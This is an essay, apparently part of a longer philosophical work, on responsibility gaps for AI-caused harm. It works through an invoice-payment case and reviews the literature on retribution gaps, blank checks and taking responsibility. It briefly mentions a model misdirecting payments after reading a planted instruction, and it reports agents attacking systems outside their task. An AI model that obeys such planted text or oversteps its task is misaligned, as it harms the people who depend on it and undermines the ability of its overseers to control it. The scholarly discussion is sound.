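No published experiment seems to have told participants that somebody had manipulated or pressured an AI into misbehaving, and then measured whom they blamed. The story in which a user orders the hacking comes closest, but in that story the AI obeys its own user and nobody deceives it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) covers the reverse case, in which a chatbot manipulates its user. When the chatbot simulated authority, 22 participants blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user.

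The invoice case would make a good test. Participants would read that a payment went to the wrong account because of a planted instruction, because of an honest bookkeeper's ambiguous note, or for no apparent reason. In half the stories, a model would make the payment. In the other half, a human clerk would make it, and a training agency would replace Firm A. The firms would take the same precautions in every story. Participants would rate each party's blame on a separate scale, then say who should explain the loss and who should pay for it.

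If the planted instruction reduced blame for the model and the clerk equally, participants would be treating it as an excuse for both. If they hardly blamed the model in any story, they would be exempting it from blame. If they blamed the firms more when the bookkeeper was honest than when C was a thief, they would be shifting blame instead of judging what the firms did. Further stories could replace the planted instruction with pressure, such as a task nobody could complete honestly.

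The experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

people, where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary. In Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, *s* for blame was between 24 and 35. With *s* = 30 and *d* = 10, each group needs about 140 people. Testing whether the instruction helps the model ten points more than the clerk takes twice as many, or about 1,700 people across the six groups.

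### What opinions can settle

Experiments like these can help predict what juries will do and which laws the public will accept. They can also show a company which ways of giving instructions tempt its staff to cheat. Philosophers often appeal to what most people would say without surveying anyone, and experiments can test those claims.

These experiments can't show who deserves blame. The user who asked for money got 50 points of blame when the AI was described as one system and 28 when it was described as two components. The user's intentions, knowledge and control were the same in both stories, so the two ratings can't both be right, and a larger sample would not show which is closer to the truth. Agreement wouldn't settle the matter either, because even if every juror blamed the clerk who had 42 seconds to check each payment, they would all be wrong.

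## Would a gap be bad, and can someone choose to fill it?

Suppose the honest bookkeeper's note misdirects thirty suppliers' money even though both firms took reasonable care. The suppliers have nobody to blame, though they may still get their money back. Whether that is bad depends on what blame would have added beyond the refund.

### What people might lose

A supplier who has waited six weeks for her money may want an explanation and an apology. She may also want the firm to owe her both, so that she can complain if it doesn't provide them, or release it from the duty if she chooses. Sparrow was writing about a much graver loss when he argued that armies owe it to the people they kill that somebody be responsible. If neither firm deserves blame, both can still explain what happened, but the supplier can't get a sincere apology from somebody who admits to having done wrong.

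In *Robots, law and the retribution gap*, Danaher (2016) argues that people who suffer harm look for someone who deserves punishment, and he expects machines to increasingly leave them without one. He calls this mismatch the retribution gap. As evidence of the desire to punish, he cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's rules, even at a loss to themselves. In other studies, people who said they favoured deterrence often punished offenders according to what they deserved. Fining a company may not satisfy the desire to punish. After the financial crisis of 2008, many people wanted individual bankers punished as well as the banks.

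Danaher holds that people deserve this kind of punishment only if they were at least grossly negligent, so there could be a retribution gap even when somebody was at fault through ordinary negligence. Large teams make such gaps more likely, because each member may have made only a small mistake.

Someone who believes in retribution could reply that nothing has gone wrong, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this but worries that frustrated people may turn on a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law. He also thinks the gap may give an opening to reformers who want less retribution.

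After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, though those vans had nothing to do with her death. In the invoice case, the most likely scapegoat is the clerk who clicked "approve". These cases are good reasons to protect people from a public that wants someone to blame, but they don't show that anyone ought to be punished.

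### A reason to build systems nobody can predict

A company might also profit from a gap. If it has to pay only for harm that reasonable tests could have revealed, it may prefer to sell a model whose harm is hard to foresee.

| | Total harm per month | Share that tests could reveal | Harm Firm A pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable model | £100,000 | 90% | £90,000 |
| Unpredictable model | £300,000 | 10% | £30,000 |

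The unpredictable model does three times as much harm but costs Firm A only a third as much.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call a related wrong "agency laundering": people hand an action over to a technology and so obscure their own responsibility for it. This can stop others from demanding that they account for the action when things go badly. Danaher worries that manufacturers could also make robots look more human to draw blame away from themselves. A chatbot's charming personality might have the same effect.

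The figures above leave out Firm A's choice between the two models. If Firm A picks the unpredictable one because the firm will then be harder to blame, it is to blame for that choice, much as John is for throwing away the operating booklet unread. So there is no gap, provided somebody can find out why Firm A made the choice. Fault would be harder to show if Firm A picked the model because it was cheaper to run and never thought about blame.

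### Are gaps harmless?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, does not deny that gaps exist, but he doubts that they are anything to worry about. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate what might go wrong, and it injures some bystanders. She could not have predicted or controlled what the vehicle did, but she is clearly to blame because she took no care. Königs concludes that gaps arise, if at all, only when nobody was careless or malicious.

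This is a good answer to the worry about incentives. Blame, punishment and claims for compensation all discourage carelessness, and a gap would not protect a careless person from any of them. Königs adds that it might even be fair to make a blameless person pay compensation.

Königs's answer works less well when outsiders can't tell which firms were careful. If they catch only one careless firm in five, the other four escape blame just as if there had been a gap. Strictly speaking, the problem is a lack of evidence, but the idea that nobody is responsible for an unpredictable machine gives those four firms a respectable excuse. Königs also sets aside partial gaps, in which responsibility is reduced rather than absent.

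Königs also rejects Sparrow's argument about respect. A government could honour the people its autonomous weapons killed by building a monument or holding a minute's silence. If it had to choose between expressing respect and saving a life, it should obviously save the life. That seems right, but a widow would not learn from a monument who sent the weapon or why. She might learn this from a public inquiry, even if it found that nobody deserved blame.

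Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition. A hurricane far out at sea that bothers nobody isn't a calamity, because a calamity has to involve loss or suffering. He thinks a gap that bothers nobody makes as little sense as a calamity without loss or suffering. Königs had anticipated this reply, and said that if the definition of a gap included its being bad, he would deny that there were any gaps. This disagreement is mostly about the word "gap". If a gap is just a wrong for which nobody can fairly be blamed, we still have to ask what harm it does.

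Champagne's more substantial objection is that if a machine is truly autonomous, its makers have no influence over its particular decisions, so it makes no sense to trace those decisions to their carelessness. If such a robot murdered people, it would make no difference whether the Taliban or Disney had built it. But makers do have influence over language models' decisions. How often OpenAI's agents attacked systems outside their task depended heavily on the software and instructions that OpenAI ran them with. Champagne also says that people can refuse to release autonomous robots. If so, releasing a robot that nobody could influence, without a very good reason, would surely be careless.

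### Reasons to welcome a gap

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that some gaps are good. He means gaps in tragic choices, where a person has two duties, can fulfil only one, and does something regrettable either way. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, may have a good reason to save the younger one but still be troubled by the older one's death.

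People facing a tragic choice can persuade themselves that it is not really tragic, leave it to somebody else, or make it and live with the consequences. Leaving it to another person usually gives that person the burden. A machine would not suffer from it, so Danaher thinks delegating the choice to one can reduce the moral and psychological burden, if we accept that nobody will be responsible for the result. He claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile, and warns that some systems would make tragic choices harder.

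In a hospital, somebody would still have to decide whether the machine should favour younger patients or sicker ones. A committee might do this better than an exhausted doctor choosing every night, because it could decide once, with time to think. But the committee would be responsible for the rule it chose.

The website Jotwell's review of Danaher's article describes his example of content moderators, who look at disturbing posts so that other people don't have to. Software that did the job equally well would spare them a great deal of distress. Much of that distress presumably comes from seeing the posts, so the software would prevent it even if the platform's managers remained fully responsible for every decision. The example is therefore a better argument for automation than for a responsibility gap. The invoice case is not a tragic choice, because Firm B had no duty to pay the wrong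 company.

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) see some value in gaps even when no choice is tragic. They imagine a government deciding who qualifies for financial help. It can use either officials or an AI system, which would make about the same number and kinds of mistakes. Either way, some people in need would not get their money. But if officials decide, some of them will also have done wrong, which is bad for them. Using the AI system would mean fewer wrongdoers without adding victims.

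Munch and colleagues think wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer even if they never get caught or feel guilty. Suppose your daughter Anna and another person, Dora, have both died in a fight. One attacked the other, who was defending herself, and only you will ever find out who the attacker was. You would still hope, for Anna's sake, that it was not her.

One objection is that people can take credit for good decisions, and would lose that credit if a machine took over. Munch and colleagues reply that avoiding wrongdoing matters more. They compare someone who judges two job applications correctly with someone who judges three correctly and rejects a fourth applicant out of racial prejudice. If a right decision were worth +10 and a wrong one −10, both would score +20, but most of us would rather be the first person. This comparison is not very convincing, because the second case also has a victim,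 and we may prefer the first case for the rejected applicant's sake rather than the decision-maker's.

Munch and colleagues claim only that there is some reason to welcome a gap, and that other reasons may outweigh it. Even if they are right, the benefit to officials seems small compared with what applicants could lose. An official who wrongly refuses a claim can apologise, and the applicant may get more from that than from a correction issued by a machine. In the bookkeeper case, replacing the clerk with a model spared a clerk from being the one who carelessly sent away thirty suppliers' money, which is a real benefit to the clerk but does not help the suppliers.

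### Doing without blame

In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) asks whether the practice of blaming people, which gaps are supposed to threaten, is worth protecting. We blame people partly to make them behave better and repair the harm they caused. But blame can also make people defensive, teach them to avoid blame rather than harm, and make it harder for people who misuse drugs to change.

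Gogoshin's main example, from the philosopher Bruce Waller, is Toyota. In its early years, Toyota fired workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid small problems. These grew into large ones, and the cars were notoriously bad. Toyota later stopped blaming individuals, thanked workers who reported problems, and looked for causes in how it organised the work. According to Waller, this change turned Toyota into a company known for its quality. He says that air traffic control made a similar change and that errors fell dramatically.

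These examples are only anecdotes, but the explanation is plausible and applies to AI developers. News of OpenAI's agents using a message board in May 2026 did not reach the leaders who handled the incident in July. Fear of blame may have had nothing to do with that, but a company needs its engineers to report such behavior promptly.

The examples are also limited because Toyota's workers and managers all wanted good cars, and most of the mistakes were presumably honest. Neither a thief like C nor an executive who profits from ignoring reports has any interest in helping Firm B improve its payments. A firm can sensibly promise not to blame an engineer who reports her own mistake while still blaming the manager who read the report and did nothing. Gogoshin leaves open whether we should give up moral responsibility altogether or only some of the practices that go with it.

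### Signing for the blame in advance

If we want somebody to be responsible, perhaps a volunteer could fill the gap. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose what they call a "blank check". Before an army uses autonomous robots, a president, general or other senior person knowingly and freely agrees to accept the blame and punishment for whatever the robots do, as one of the burdens of high office. If nobody is willing to agree, the army should not use the robots.

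Champagne and Tonkens compare a person who chooses to take the blame for what robots do to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for what the officers under her do even if nothing she did led to it. Someone who knows that she will be punished if the robots commit a massacre also has a strong reason to test them first. Champagne and Tonkens would give her the credit if the robots did something admirable.

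The blank check goes further than the existing doctrine of command responsibility, because a commander who signs it is responsible even if she was not at fault. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, explains that the existing doctrine holds a commander responsible only if she had effective control over her subordinates, knew or should have known about their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them.

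Kiener objects that a signature cannot make anyone blameworthy. Whether the general deserves blame depends on whether she was at fault, and signing doesn't change that, just as nobody becomes hateful by declaring that others may hate them. A law could still punish her without fault, but he thinks this would be unfair for something as grave as a war crime, especially as she could not know in advance what she was agreeing to. Letting her decide each time whether to accept responsibility would be fairer, but she might refuse, and then the gap would remain.

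Kiener's objection seems decisive about culpability. Suppose Firm B's finance director agrees in advance to answer for whatever the model does, and the honest bookkeeper's note then causes the model to misdirect the thirty payments. If she took every reasonable precaution, she is no more culpable than before she agreed. She is answerable because she agreed to be, and she may be liable if she promised to give up her bonus.

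But the signature can affect culpability indirectly. By signing, she takes on a duty to find out how the model works and to stop the firm from using it if it is unsafe. If she signs without asking any questions, she is careless and can deserve blame for that, in which case there was never a gap to fill.

A company could easily misuse this arrangement. Suppose Firm B expects one scandal over its payments every ten years, costing it £5 million in lost business, and could halve that loss by dismissing a named culprit. Having someone sign would then save it an average of £250,000 a year. Firm B could pay the signer £100,000 a year and still save £150,000, and this might be cheaper than making the payments safer.

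Champagne and Tonkens consider the cynical objection that after each disaster a new volunteer will simply replace the last. They reply that people learn from what happened to their predecessors, so fewer will come forward. That may be true of generals who face prison, but it is less likely if the volunteers are executives who can expect a comfortable early retirement. The arrangement would be harder to abuse if the person who signed had the power to stop the firm from using the model and her signature did not excuse anyone else.

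### Taking responsibility afterwards

Kiener (2025) thinks people can make themselves answerable, even though they can't make themselves culpable. He treats taking responsibility as a "normative power", the ability to change people's duties by saying so, as we do when we promise something. Someone who had a part in developing or using an AI system can say, before or after it does harm, that she will answer for it. She then has a duty to explain what happened, and may also have to apologise, check on the victims and help prevent a repetition.

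His argument relies on the comparison with promises. A promise is valuable partly because it gives the other person a claim, which they can insist on or give up. Victims similarly have an interest in having a claim to an explanation, rather than depending on somebody's goodwill. A stranger could not give them such a claim, because she has no connection to the harm and would have nothing to explain. Her offer might even seem insulting.

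Kiener argues that volunteering can still matter even if the victims' need for an explanation is enough to create the duty, because a promise can matter when a duty already exists. If a friend who has often helped you needs help moving house, you probably ought to help him anyway, but promising to come on Saturday makes the duty more definite.

This reply also helps with a difficulty in Kiener's later work, where he argues that everybody who contributed to a harm is already answerable for it. If so, the thirty suppliers could demand explanations from dozens of people and might not get a proper one from any of them. If Firm A's head of product tells them that she will answer for the mistake, they know whom to contact and can complain if she doesn't respond. This does not make her culpable, and she is not liable unless she also promises them money.

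This does not guarantee that anyone will take responsibility, because people can decline. A firm could require it for certain jobs, which would be fairer than requiring people to accept punishment, because explaining oneself is a much lighter burden. That also makes it easy for a company to take responsibility in this sense. A chief executive who announces that she takes "full responsibility" and then refuses to answer questions has given the suppliers nothing. Even if she answers every question, her firm may still have been careless, so accepting her apology should not end the inquiry.

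According to Gogoshin, the philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that computer professionals have a duty to take responsibility for what their systems do, even though they do not seem to be morally responsible for it. Goetze calls their connection with the systems "moral entanglement". The responsibility is vicarious, meaning that they bear it for something other than their own acts. Similarly, a parent might apologise to a neighbour when her toddler breaks a window. Even if she did nothing wrong, it would be odd of her to walk away.

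In the bookkeeper case, Goetze's duty would fall on Firm A's engineers, making them answerable but not culpable. Unlike Kiener's power, it would not depend on their generosity. But it may fall on the wrong people. An engineer who argued against selling the model for use in payments would have to answer for it, while the sales director who overruled her might not count as a computer professional. A company could also exploit this by sending its engineers to face the public while the people who made the decision stayed out of sight. The duty would be fairer if it extended to whoever approved the sale.

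### Control and benefit

A rule could also assign responsibility without waiting for volunteers, by looking at how much control each party had beforehand and how much it expected to gain. Suppose the suppliers cannot recover £60,000 of the misdirected money. Firm A earns £2,000 a month from supplying the model, and Firm B saves £10,000 a month in wages by using it. If they shared the loss in proportion to these benefits, Firm A would pay £10,000 and Firm B £50,000. If we also decided that they had equal control beforehand, and gave control and benefit equal weight, Firm A's share would be

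½ × (½ + ⅙) = ⅓

so it would pay £20,000 and Firm B £40,000. The bookkeeper's employer would have to return whatever it still had, but it would not share the loss, because it neither controlled the model nor expected to gain from it.

This is a reasonable way to decide who pays for the harm, and like strict liability, it doesn't require fault, but it is a poor way to assign blame. A charity that recklessly used a model would be culpable even if it gained nothing, while a firm that earned a fortune from a carefully tested model might not be culpable. Control beforehand matters more to culpability, but only if someone used that control badly, as the drunk driver did by choosing to drink.

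However, the rule could remove the reason to build unpredictable systems. If Firm A had to pay a third of all the harm in the earlier example, foreseeable or not, the predictable model would cost it about £33,000 a month and the unpredictable one £100,000. But Firm A might argue that it had less control over the unpredictable model and should pay a smaller share. The rule works only if it counts Firm A's control over whether to sell the model, which does not shrink when the model becomes harder to predict.
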